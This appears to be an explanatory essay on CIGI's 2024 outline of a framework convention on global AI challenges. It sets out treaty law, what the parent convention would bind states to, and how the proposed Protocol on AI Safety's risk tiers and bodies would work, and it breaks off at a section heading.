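# Think-tank drafts of a framework convention on global AI challenges

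## What is a framework convention, and what is a think-tank draft of one?

A framework convention is a treaty that sets objectives, general duties and standing bodies, and leaves detailed rules to later agreements. The best-known example is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. States have used framework conventions mainly for environmental problems, but policy researchers have recently proposed one for artificial intelligence.

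The most prominent of these proposals is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian institute. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) argue that some risks of advanced AI cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its citizens without cooperating with others. They want states to adopt a general treaty quickly and then add protocols (further treaties with specific duties) on the most urgent issues.

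The value of such a treaty would depend on which duties would bind states from the start and which would require another negotiation. Distinguishing the two requires some knowledge of treaty law.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A treaty's title normally has no legal effect. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists "convention", "charter", "agreement" and "protocol" among the usual titles, and basically the same rules apply to all of them. Whether an agreement is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties.

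A large treaty passes through several stages before it binds anyone. Negotiators first adopt the text, settling its form and content. At an international conference, this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Governments then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed is not yet bound by the treaty's duties, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

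Ratification is the formal act, after signature, by which a state accepts the treaty as binding. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can usually join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state may also attach a reservation, a declaration that excludes or changes a provision for itself, as long as the treaty allows this and the reservation does not contradict the treaty's purpose.

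A treaty does not bind the states that have ratified it until it enters into force. Most multilateral treaties enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified them, and some also require that states of a certain category be among them. From that date the treaty binds its parties, the states that have consented to it. It does not bind a state that took part in every negotiating session and signed but never ratified.

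The climate convention went from adoption to entry into force in under two years. An intergovernmental committee adopted the text on 9 May 1992, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee for a Framework Convention* (1992), and states signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June. Signing did not yet commit them to it, and the European Community's decision to approve the convention still referred to what it would require "when ratified". The convention entered into force ninety days after the fiftieth ratification, on a date the United Nations Treaty Series gives as 21 March 1994.

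### Two steps instead of one

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of what a framework convention on AI might look like, Villalobos and Maas define a framework convention as a generally multilateral, law-making treaty that begins with underspecified duties and specifies them later through protocols. Most treaties, by contrast, are meant to settle their subject in one text. "Law-making" here means that each party owes its duties whether or not the other parties perform theirs, whereas under some treaties one side's performance depends on the other's.

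The general treaty is the parent convention. A protocol made under it is a separate treaty, and each state decides whether to join it. A state can therefore be a party to the parent convention for decades without accepting any protocol. Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention, although some conventions have implementing agreements that other states may join. "Protocol" here means the second step, though in diplomacy it can also mean a treaty that only amends an older one. The United Nations Treaty Collection uses the ozone treaties as its example. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer set general objectives, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol set specific obligations on ozone-depleting substances.

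The alternative is the piecemeal approach, in which states make separate treaties on single issues with no common parent convention. For AI, this might mean one treaty on autonomous weapons and another on the most powerful models. Each would have its own membership and its own threshold for entry into force, and nobody would have a duty to call a meeting when a third problem appeared. A framework convention would put these subjects under one objective and give its parties a regular place to negotiate about them. Whether that is worth the delay is disputed, and depends partly on how much the parent convention contains.

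Framework conventions have no special standing in law. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties before framework conventions had become an established technique, and it sets no separate rules for them. In *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, the legal scholar Matz-Lück (2009) notes that they share common characteristics but have no legal definition or fixed model. She also cautions that framework conventions and protocols are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements, because ordinary treaty law applies to both. A protocol needs its own adoption, ratifications and entry into force, so each state must be asked for its consent twice.

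A treaty's title doesn't settle whether it is a framework convention. The ozone convention works as one without having "framework" in its name. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights is titled a framework convention, but Villalobos and Maas distinguish it from the open, global instrument they have in mind, partly because states outside the original group need the parties' unanimous consent to join.

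### Objectives, duties and bodies

Villalobos and Maas, following Matz-Lück, find at least three types of clause in a normal framework convention. Some set objectives, some place broad duties on the parties, and some create the bodies that keep the process going. The climate convention has all three.

Article 2 of the United Nations (1992) text sets the convention's objective, which is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. The article gives no figure for that level and no year for reaching it. The same objective applies to "any related legal instruments" that the parties may adopt later, so the negotiators set the purpose of protocols that nobody had drafted. An objective clause gives later negotiators an agreed purpose on which to base their arguments.

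Article 4 contains the broad duties. Every party must "formulate, implement, publish and regularly update" national programmes with measures against climate change. This is an up-front duty, meaning that it binds a party as soon as the parent convention is in force for it, with no further negotiation. It is also vague, since the clause does not specify how far a government must cut its emissions or by when.

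A duty like this is legally binding even though it is vague. Villalobos and Maas stress that such commitments bind from entry into force, although protocols will normally specify them later. Vagueness does lower what a duty demands and make a breach harder to prove. A government that published no programme would breach the climate convention, but one that published a feeble programme would be much harder to fault, because the clause doesn't say how strong the programme must be.

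Duties within one article can vary a good deal in how vague they are. Another paragraph of Article 4 obliges parties to take climate change into account in their social, economic and environmental policies "to the extent feasible", using methods that each country chooses for itself. This leaves almost all the judgement to the party itself. The duty to publish an inventory of national emissions is much firmer, since anyone can check whether the inventory exists. But it is still incomplete, because parties must use comparable methods of counting, and the convention left those methods to be agreed at a later meeting.

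The counting methods are a deferred matter, a question that a treaty or draft names but leaves to a protocol, a later decision or a body that does not exist yet. They did not need a protocol. Some deferred matters need a new treaty, which each state must ratify to take part, and others need only a decision at a meeting. The label "to be settled later" covers both, although a new treaty can take far longer.

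Framework conventions usually create a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all the states that have joined, which reviews the treaty and negotiates protocols. They also usually create a secretariat for the administrative work. A convention can define the Conference's duties loosely or tightly. The climate convention required its Conference, at its first session, to review whether the developed countries' commitments on emissions were adequate and to take "appropriate action", which might include amending them. It also required a second review by the end of 1998. The parties therefore had to consider the question, though they could still disagree about the answer, and a protocol would still need their separate consent.

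As Villalobos and Maas point out, none of these clauses is unique to framework conventions. Many ordinary treaties also have objectives and a secretariat. Framework conventions are distinctive because their clauses serve as the basis for a second step.

### The hybrid form

If states already agree on one part of a problem, they can write detailed rules for that part into the parent convention and defer the rest. Villalobos and Maas favour this model, called a hybrid convention, for AI.

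Their example, taken from Matz-Lück, is the Basel Convention of 1989 on hazardous waste. Its negotiators agreed on detailed obligations for moving waste across borders but left open who pays when a shipment does damage. Article 12, reproduced on the Basel Convention's *Convention text* page, requires only that the parties work together towards adopting a protocol on liability and compensation "as soon as practicable". This duty to cooperate is binding, but it has no deadline and carries no consequence if the parties never adopt a protocol.

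The conference that adopted the convention in March 1989 also set up a working group on liability. The Conference of the Parties created another at its first meeting, in December 1992, and negotiations on the liability protocol began in 1993. The parties adopted the protocol at their fifth meeting, on 10 December 1999. The exporter is strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, until the disposal company takes possession of the waste, after which the disposal company is strictly liable. Both must hold insurance or some other financial guarantee.

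The Basel Protocol needs twenty ratifications or accessions to enter into force and has twelve, according to the United Nations' official status record, *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements*. Thirteen states signed it, ten of them European, but only Colombia went on to ratify. The other eleven parties, seven of them African, joined by accession without having signed. The protocol was meant to address developing countries' worries that they lacked the money and technology to deal with illegal dumping and accidental spills. The pattern suggests that the states with the most to gain joined, while those whose exporters would have carried the liability mostly did not, though the record does not include their reasons.

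The Basel Convention included the shipment rules, so every state that joined it accepted them. The liability rules were left for later negotiation, and although they date from 1999, they still bind no one. It is fair to conclude that a promise to negotiate secures much less than a rule, even when the promise is binding and the parties start work on it at once. But Basel is a single case, and deferred matters do not always come to nothing. The Montreal Protocol was adopted only two years after its parent convention.

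### What an institute's draft is

A think tank's draft treaty has no legal force. Only states, and international organisations with the power to make treaties, can conclude one, as the United Nations Treaty Collection explains. CIGI is neither, and its paper carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. For any of its ideas to bind a government, states would have to negotiate and adopt a text that included them, and enough states would then have to ratify it. The wording would probably change before adoption.

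Private drafts can still matter politically. One precedent is a draft framework convention that a leading scholar published in 2020, during the long effort to write a treaty on business and human rights. According to Völkerrechtsblog's symposium introduction, *Framing Business & Human Rights?*, a later proposal from the United States gave the idea of a framework convention new momentum. Some participants welcomed it as a more realistic route, while others saw it as a distraction from the binding treaty already under negotiation. The American proposal did not give the scholar's text any legal force.

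People use "draft" for documents at very different levels of completeness. The least complete is a call for a treaty, which names an aim and perhaps a model to copy. In 2015, the researcher Daniel Dewey suggested an "AI development convention" with strict safety rules for certain kinds of AI development. Villalobos and Maas note many proposals for AI treaties and institutions, but complain that most lack detailed analysis of treaty design.

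An outline goes further by listing the objective, principles, likely duties and bodies that a treaty should contain, but it does not fix the wording. The most complete kind of draft is a text in articles, with definitions, operative provisions, and clauses on how many ratifications bring the treaty into force and how a party may leave. States could in principle adopt such a text as it stands, whereas an outline would first have to be turned into treaty language.

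The CIGI paper is an outline. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe its contents as "preliminary suggestions", and their next steps include working on a model convention and starting a process to draft the agreements. A few sentences are worded like a treaty, with "shall" used for what states would have to do, but they are offered as possibilities for a first protocol. Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't propose a number of ratifications needed for the convention to take effect.

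The proposal is an outline, which limits how precisely anyone can judge it. Readers can tell which subjects the first treaty would cover and which it would postpone, but not how much a given duty would require. That depends on precise wording, such as the climate convention's "to the extent feasible", and negotiators usually argue over such phrases until the last night of talks.

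## What would the CIGI draft bind states to from the start?

Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the contents of the parent convention in fewer than 500 words of CIGI's 34-page discussion paper. They use most of the rest to argue that states need a treaty or to sketch the first protocol. But that short description covers everything that would bind a state whether or not it joined a protocol.

### The case for a treaty

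Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare, Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara wrote the paper for CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, a programme on the international governance of severe AI risks. Cass-Beggs, who directs the initiative, used to be head of strategic foresight at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In 2024 the four authors thought there was a small chance that AI systems posing global risks would appear within a few years, and they wanted governments to have an agreement ready in case that happened. The paper's stated purpose is to inform discussion of how states can prepare.

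Cass-Beggs and colleagues start from three challenges that they think no government can meet alone. One is sharing the benefits of AI. They expect markets to leave many people without access, supply too few global public goods such as vaccines, and concentrate the profits. On access, they cite figures that 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. They also argue that governments and companies will be more willing to promise to share the gains before anyone has made them.

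Another challenge is reducing global risks, and the paper concentrates on two. People might use AI as a weapon, for instance to engineer a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and people might lose control of autonomous systems. The paper concedes that extreme outcomes may seem unlikely, but says nobody can currently rule them out.

The remaining challenge is making legitimate decisions. A small, unrepresentative group in rich countries decides which AI systems to build and release, although the consequences may affect everyone. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a fairer process in place before humanity has to decide whether to build systems far more capable than people, or what rights such systems should have.

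They also note that states have strong incentives to break joint commitments for their own advantage, and conclude that cooperation will probably require verifiable and enforceable agreements. Their parent convention would provide very little verification or enforcement.

### The parent convention, part by part

A clause in a treaty like this can create a duty to act, such as publishing an inventory of emissions, or a duty to negotiate. Some clauses impose no duty and only guide how lawyers and diplomats read the others. These still carry legal weight, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to interpret a treaty's terms in the light of its object and purpose.

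The suggested objective is to ensure the development of "beneficial, safe and inclusive artificial intelligence on behalf of all humanity". Three sub-objectives repeat the three challenges. These objectives guide interpretation, but more loosely than the climate convention's objective does. That objective refers to the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, which can be measured, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of whether AI is inclusive.

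Next come the principles, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues intend "to guide participating states in their negotiations and decision-making processes". They suggest six:

1. The parties would recognise that international cooperation on advanced AI is necessary. This is a guide to interpretation and adds almost nothing, since a state that ratifies an AI treaty has presumably accepted the point.
2. They would affirm the need for inclusive decisions, so that benefits and risks fall equitably across humanity. This is also a guide, but a more useful one. A poorer country could cite it against a protocol that a few AI powers had written among themselves. That argument might come up early, because the paper would allow a core group to adopt the safety protocol first.
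3. They would assert that the extent of cooperation should be proportionate to the scale of the challenge. This is a guide, and it leaves open who judges the scale.
4. They would assert that joint action must be enough to be fully effective, while infringing as little as possible on state sovereignty and other goals. Both sides of almost any dispute could quote this guide. A government that wanted inspectors in foreign data centres would rely on the first half, and a government that refused to admit them would rely on the second.
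5. They would commit to addressing the wide range of global challenges from AI, starting with the most urgent, such as critical risks to public safety. This is the only principle that begins with "commit", and it comes closest to a duty to negotiate. It is still weaker than the liability clause in the Basel Convention, which at least named the protocol that the parties had to work towards.
6. They would recognise that joint action should be ready for worst-case scenarios and adaptable to others. With firmer wording this could become a duty to act, for example by keeping a national emergency plan. As it stands it is a guide.

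The convention would also create a Conference of the Parties to guide later talks on protocols. This supports a duty to negotiate, though the paper doesn't spell one out. Unlike the climate convention, the draft gives the Conference no question it must answer and sets no date for a first meeting. Membership is also slightly ambiguous, because Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe a conference "of signatory states", but a state that has signed a treaty without ratifying it usually attends such meetings only as an observer.

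Finally, the CIGI draft mentions that framework conventions typically include mechanisms to review implementation, promote compliance and resolve disputes, but it doesn't draft any of them. These mechanisms would be the most likely source of a real duty to act, since review clauses often require each party to report on what it has done. But the draft doesn't ask parties to the convention to adopt any national measures, so they would have nothing to report on. A compliance mechanism would have the same problem, since it can only promote compliance with duties that exist.

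A dispute clause would probably add a duty to seek a peaceful settlement. The value of that duty depends on what happens when talks fail. The climate convention lets either side request conciliation after twelve months, but a party faces compulsory arbitration or a case at the International Court of Justice only if it has separately agreed to that. The outline contains no hint of whether an AI convention should copy this arrangement or go further.

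### What a state would owe if it joined no protocol

Suppose a country ratifies the convention but declines the first protocol CIGI proposes, which covers global public safety and security risks from AI (the "Protocol on AI Safety" for short). A company in that country then prepares to train a system that other governments believe nobody could control.

One of the duties suggested for the protocol would bar the country from allowing the development of a system that posed an unacceptable risk. The convention has no such rule. Other parties could raise the matter at the Conference, quote the principle about worst-case scenarios and ask for an explanation, but they could not point to a specific duty that the country had broken. The country would owe them a discussion in good faith and perhaps, depending on clauses that are still unwritten, a report and a share of the running costs.

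So the CIGI draft seems to require little of states beyond taking part in talks. It may not require even that, because the outline contains no explicit duty to attend. The climate convention required more from the start, including inventories and national programmes.

The final wording could change this somewhat. If negotiators began the objective with "Parties shall ensure", it would create a duty to act, though a very vague one. The paper also describes the principles as a foundation of "values, priorities and commitments", so some of them may have been meant to bind states. But turning the present list into a duty that a government could clearly breach would take considerable redrafting.

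A better defence of the proposal is that Cass-Beggs and colleagues never meant the convention to stand alone. They want states to adopt it and the first protocol or protocols as soon as possible, with universal agreement on principles alongside "equally rapid concrete cooperation among key actors". A state that joined both the convention and a protocol could face strict duties. But the states with the most advanced AI companies would have the most to give up under a protocol, and they could ratify the convention without one.

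Countries hoping for a share of AI's benefits would be in a similar position. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that promises to redistribute AI's gains are easier to obtain and more likely to last if states make them early. That reasoning supports including at least a minimal promise in the first treaty. But the outline includes benefit sharing only in the objective and leaves the commitment to one of nine possible protocols, which states might negotiate after the gains have begun to arrive.

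### Why most institutions would come later

The paper's one stated reason for leaving most new bodies to protocols is speed. It says it "may be advisable" to wait "in the interest of reaching swift agreement". It doesn't elaborate, but the reasoning is easy to infer. A government can endorse safe and inclusive AI without knowing who will enforce it, but once a treaty creates an enforcement body, that government will want to know how many seats it gets, whether it has a veto, what it must pay and whether inspectors can enter its laboratories.

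These questions would be especially acute for the bodies CIGI has in mind, which include a political council that could apply sanctions and a joint laboratory with the sole right to train AI systems above a certain threshold. The United States and China seem unlikely to agree quickly on who would control such a laboratory. There is also a practical reason to wait, since an inspectorate is difficult to design before anyone has agreed on what it will inspect.

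One drawback of waiting, however, is that negotiators would have to write the safety protocol without help from the proposed scientific commission, which would assess how dangerous different types of AI system are. The commission would be set up only with the protocol itself. The climate convention, by contrast, set up a standing body for scientific advice in the parent treaty. Negotiators could partly make up for this by using an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI that governments have already backed.

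Creating institutions through a protocol could also leave some states unrepresented, because such bodies normally answer to the parties to that protocol. A country that had joined only the convention could attend the Conference and still have no vote when the council set the thresholds for acceptable risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a globally representative process to make those decisions. They suggest that the same institutions could serve several protocols, but this wouldn't by itself give a seat to a state outside the protocol that created them.

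The outline doesn't mention a secretariat, so it is unclear who would organise meetings or circulate proposals between them. A separate CIGI paper, *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024), calls on private donors to set up a temporary body that could fill part of the institutional gap. This body might supply expertise, but it would have no authority over states.

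Villalobos and Maas, who argue for a fuller first treaty, thank Cass-Beggs and Clare for comments on their chapter. Cass-Beggs and Clare therefore knew of the argument, and their thin parent convention looks like a deliberate choice to prioritize speed.

### What a treaty text would still need

The outline refers in passing to "other implementing clauses", the routine provisions at the end of a treaty. Several of these would determine whether this treaty could work. If negotiators left them out, general treaty law would fill some of the gaps, sometimes with awkward results.

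- Entry into force. If a treaty is silent on this, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties delays it until every negotiating state has consented to be bound. One reluctant government could hold up a treaty whose main selling point is speed.
- Voting. The text would have to say whether the Conference decides by consensus or by majority. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus, and a few objectors can block a result that nearly everyone else supports.
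- Funding. Someone must pay for meetings and staff, and for delegates from poorer countries if the process is to be inclusive. The climate convention also required developed countries to help others meet the costs of compliance. CIGI's outline has no equivalent.
- Withdrawal. Where a treaty has no exit clause, a party can leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice. Governments would probably want something clearer before they joined.
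- Scope. The paper explains in a footnote what people mean by artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but it offers no legal definition of the systems that the convention would cover. It lists military AI as a possible protocol topic, which implies that the convention would extend to armed forces. Some governments would want to settle that before signing.
- Protocols and amendments. The text would need to say who can propose a protocol, what majority adopts it and whether a state outside the convention may join. It would also need a procedure for amending the convention itself, and a rule on whether states can attach reservations.

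A small research team could produce all of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, has written a much more complete draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty's fifteen articles include one each on disputes, amendment and orderly withdrawal. The comparison isn't entirely fair to CIGI, which set out to start a discussion, whereas MIRI set out to draft an agreement.

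### What CIGI has published since

Work on a model convention was among the paper's next steps, but the initiative's main publications since then have gone in other directions.

The first of them, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), develops one of the institutions that the outline leaves for later. It examines how several countries might run a shared laboratory for highly advanced AI, compares this with a national crash programme, an "AGI Manhattan Project", and draws lessons about containment and decision-making from the highest-security biological laboratories. It also considers how to prevent leaks and how the laboratory should respond if its work revealed a global security threat. This detail is useful for a future protocol, but it adds nothing to the parent convention.

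The second, *AI National Security Scenarios*, is a special report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, published in 2026. It grew out of a workshop that CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held in Ottawa in March 2025. About thirty people attended, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use the discussions to explore how AI might develop by 2030. Their warning is stronger than the 2024 paper's, and they write that superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away. They recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing it until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

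Their view of the treaty needed has also shifted. They think that preventing uncontrollable superintelligence will probably take a binding agreement "at a minimum, between leading AI powers", and they cite the 2024 paper as an example. If those powers are unwilling, they want other governments to lay the foundations of agreements that the powers could join later. Either a framework convention or a narrow treaty between two countries would fit this advice, and they don't recommend one over the other.

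Cass-Beggs made the broader case again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, naming artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as the developments for which the world is least prepared, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). New Kerala's *India's Crucial Role in Uniting World on AI Governance, Says Global Expert* (2026) reports that Cass-Beggs also called for countries to define safety limits together before anyone creates a superintelligence that humans cannot control.

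There is no sign that a model text of the convention followed. The best evidence is that Cass-Beggs and da Mota's 2026 special report cites the discussion paper, and no later draft, as an example of a binding agreement. CIGI's *Sitemap* (2026), which indexes the institute's newsletter posts, has no title about a framework convention on AI through August, though CIGI would be unlikely to publish a model text in a newsletter. The initiative continues, and CIGI's *Publications* page still listed it among the institute's research programmes in July 2026. CIGI has also published a separate convention proposal by Maral Niazi. The 2024 outline appears to remain the fullest version of the convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed.

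## What does the CIGI draft leave to protocols, and how would the first one work?

Almost everything that a government would have to do under the CIGI proposal is in the protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues name nine possible topics, lettered A to I, and sort them under the convention's three objectives:

- Sharing benefits. Protocol A would ensure wide and fair access to safe AI tools and skills, B would use AI to produce global public goods, and C would spread the productivity gains from AI across the world.
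- Reducing risks. Protocol D, the Protocol on AI Safety, would deal with threats to global public safety such as weaponization and loss of control. E would prevent concentrations of power in the control of AI, F would protect freedom of thought from AI "super-persuasion", and G would reduce global risks from military uses.
- Making decisions. Protocol H would provide for legitimate and effective decisions on AI developments that affect all humanity, and I would encourage worldwide reflection on artificial general intelligence and sentient AI.

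The nine topics are only examples. The CIGI draft acknowledges that existing agreements may already cover some of them and that separate treaties might suit others better. Some topics also overlap. For example, an autonomous weapon that could escape human control would fall under both D and G. The duties suggested for D make no exception for armed forces, so they would apply to a military programme even if states never negotiated G.

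### Why safety would come first

Cass-Beggs and colleagues give three reasons for negotiating the safety protocol early. The harm could be enormous, possibly trillions of dollars in damage and millions or even billions of deaths. It could also come within a few years or less. Finally, they expect agreement on safety to be somewhat easier than on the other topics, because every society wants to avoid mass death. They add that governments can negotiate several protocols at once, and that some of the others may be just as urgent.

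Severity and short timelines are good reasons to start early. The argument from shared interest is weaker, because two governments can both want to avoid a catastrophe and still disagree about which of them should stop building the system that might cause it. States without leading AI companies would give up less, but they might still want something in return for signing, such as a promise under Protocol C.

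### Principles and duties

The principles suggested for the Protocol on AI Safety would require any global restriction to be proportionate to a system's risk, defined as likelihood times severity. Restrictions would also have to provide reliable safety from global catastrophe, with an adequate margin of error, while doing as little damage as possible to goals such as innovation, privacy and liberty. Parties should accept global risks only where global benefits justify them, and decisions should be made through a legitimate, globally representative process. The last principle is consideration for future generations.

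Defining risk as likelihood times severity makes even a small chance of harm to everyone a large risk. A one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people equals 800,000 expected deaths, and more if future generations are counted. Proportionality could therefore be used to justify severe restrictions as well as to limit them, even for a system that will almost certainly do no harm.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest three duties for negotiators to consider:

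- A prohibition. Within its "sphere of effective control", a state may not let anyone build or use an AI system whose risk to global public safety is unacceptable, except with permission from the international community.
- A duty to enforce common standards. States must follow and enforce the rules that the international community sets. These could cover risk thresholds, AI developers, companies that supply computing power, liability, and the accreditation of outside safety evaluators.
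- A duty to cooperate with verification, for instance by accepting appropriate monitoring of AI facilities.

"Effective control" could reach beyond a state's borders, perhaps to a data centre that its government runs abroad. It is less clear whether it would cover a private company's foreign subsidiary. "The international community" is vaguer, because no body of that name exists to set standards or grant exceptions. The phrase presumably refers to the institutions that the protocol would create.

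The duty to enforce common standards is probably the most demanding of the three, because a state that accepted it would be promising to enforce rules that nobody had written yet. Parliaments sometimes agree to this, but they usually want to know who will write the rules and whether their own government can block one.

### Four tiers and five bodies

The protocol would sort both existing and proposed AI systems into four tiers by their assessed risk to global public safety.

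| Tier | Assessed risk | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions. Governments may regulate as they like, though shared liability rules may still apply. |
| Two | Manageable | Everyone involved in developing or using the system needs a licence. National authorities may run the licensing under common standards. |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system. |
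| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better controls lower the risk to a tolerable level. |

A licence for a tier-two system could require outside safety evaluations and cybersecurity strong enough to stop hackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Read literally, the licensing rule would also require every user of a tier-two chatbot to hold a licence, perhaps unintentionally. Tier three exists because of fears that competing companies or countries will cut corners on safety. A "tolerable" system faces much tighter limits than a "manageable" one, so the labels can mislead. A system moved out of tier four would normally go into tier three, so its developer still could not build it.

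Five bodies would run this arrangement, and states could create them or adapt existing organisations:

- The council would take the political decisions. It would set the thresholds between tiers, choose priorities for joint AI development, decide on enforcement and handle amendments to the protocol. It would also hold deliberative assemblies.
- The commission would assess the risk of different types of AI system and keep its assessments up to date. It would use the best available evidence, including tests of dangerous capabilities, along with proxies such as the amount of computing power used in training. It would advise the council and the agency.
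- The agency would write the licensing standards, develop a liability framework and accredit the organisations that license and audit AI companies. In a country without such an organisation, it would do the licensing itself. It would also monitor governments and companies, and recommend how member states should respond to violations.
- The laboratory would have the only computing facility with permission to train systems too risky to license. It could do so where the council authorized it on the agency's recommendation, and where the potential global benefits justified it. It would also do safety research for everyone.
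- The adjudicator would settle disputes between states and hear cases from countries without adequate laws of their own. It would send its findings to the council and could recommend remedies or penalties.

The council would be very powerful. It would adopt the legal frameworks that the adjudicator applies and then decide how to respond to the adjudicator's findings, and no other body in the outline could overrule it. Its role in amendments would need careful drafting, because under general treaty law an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

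### An invented system, step by step

A made-up case shows how the bodies would work together. A company in a country that has joined the protocol plans to train Larch, an AI system that would design drugs and run laboratory experiments without supervision.

The commission might learn about Larch from the agency's monitoring, or from the firm that rents out the computing power, which might have to report it as a condition of its licence. But the outline doesn't require a developer to notify anyone, and it doesn't set a deadline, such as the start of training, for the commission to finish its assessment.

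The commission then estimates the risk. Larch can't be tested because it doesn't exist yet, so the members work from its planned computing power and from tests of similar systems. Their estimates of the chance that Larch would cause a global catastrophe in a given year range from one in 5 million to one in 50,000. The outline has no rule on how to choose the members or how they should settle such a disagreement. It is also unclear whether Larch would get its own assessment, since the commission's stated job is to assess "various types" of AI systems.

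In this example, the council has already set the thresholds. It treats a yearly risk below one in 10 million as negligible, up to one in a million as manageable, and up to one in 10,000 as tolerable. These figures are invented, because the CIGI draft doesn't propose any. The lowest estimate would put Larch in tier two, where the company could apply for a licence, and the highest would put it in tier three. Under the draft, the most conservative estimates should inform such decisions, so Larch goes into tier three. The draft doesn't specify whether the commission, the agency or the council makes the placement, and it gives the company no right of appeal.

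Larch's home government must now stop the company. The prohibition might not require this, because it covers only unacceptable risks and the council has classed Larch's risk as tolerable. The government would instead have to act under its duty to enforce common standards. The outline does not specify whether the company would receive compensation or have to hand its designs to the laboratory.

Placing Larch in tier three doesn't guarantee that anyone builds it. The agency would have to recommend it and the council would have to authorize it, after weighing the potential new drugs against a risk that might be as high as one in 50,000 a year. The council would have no formula for that comparison. If it refused, nobody could build Larch, much as if it had been in tier four.

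The home government might also let the company go ahead. The agency could then recommend a response to the other members, the adjudicator could hear a dispute and suggest penalties, and the council could decide on enforcement. The outline sets no deadlines for these steps, so the company might finish training Larch before the council decides.

### Slow progress and fast progress

Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate the protocol with two opposite scenarios. In one, AI capabilities advance more slowly than expected while researchers make breakthroughs in safety and control. Few systems could cause a global catastrophe, and national governments could regulate most of them. International rules would cover the basics, such as cybersecurity for the most powerful models and limits on openly releasing models that could cause widespread harm. The laboratory would have little exclusive work, and tier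 four would be empty.

In the other scenario, capabilities advance rapidly and nobody finds a reliable way to control the systems. Licensing would have to stop everyone inside the regime from building dangerous models and keep computing power and other essential inputs away from everyone outside it. Only the joint laboratory could develop many of the most advanced systems, and even it would not train the most powerful ones possible.

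The CIGI draft suggests that reality could end up close to either scenario or between them, and could shift from one towards the other. A safety breakthrough might move many systems into lower tiers, while a more efficient training method might put dangerous capabilities within reach of far more people. The protocol's main attraction is that the same institutions could handle either change without a new treaty.

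Applying a stricter tier to a system already in use would be much harder. If the commission discovered that a widely used model belonged in tier three, every company and government running it would have to switch it off, since only the laboratory may run such systems. This might be possible if one company hosted the model on its own servers, but it would be close to impossible if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights.

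Cass-Beggs and da Mota seem to place the world nearer to the fast scenario. Their 2026 report calls a stall in AI progress unlikely. They also think it highly unrealistic that people could reliably control a superintelligence developed by 2030, given the low investment in control research and the difficulty of controlling something much more intelligent than they are. If they are right, the laboratory and the ban would matter much more than licensing, which the outline describes in more detail.

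### Who decides how much risk is too much?

The tiers depend on two judgements that Cass-Beggs and colleagues want to keep separate. They give the council the political question of how much risk society should tolerate. How much risk a particular system poses is a technical question, which they leave to "the best available science" and therefore mainly to the commission. Cass-Beggs and da Mota repeat the distinction, and would involve citizens and civil society in the political question.

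This makes sense in principle. Engineers have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable, and a vote among governments can't establish how likely a system is to escape control. Other dangerous industries already work this way. The example in the CIGI paper is nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a plant to be below one in 10,000 per year. A hundred plants at that limit would together have one such accident a century on average.

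Regulators also have rules for risks that fall between clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the British nuclear rules, which treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Cass-Beggs and colleagues use the same phrase as an example of adequate safety, but their middle tiers also determine who may build a system, as well as how carefully they must build it.

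The nuclear comparison leaves open the political question of whether a limit should apply to each AI system or to all of them together. Suppose ten systems each had an independent one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. Together they would pose a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, or about 5 percent over fifty years. Every system would meet the limit, but many governments would probably reject the total. The outline calls for assessing systems separately and has no cap on the combined risk.

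### Can anyone estimate the risk in 2026?

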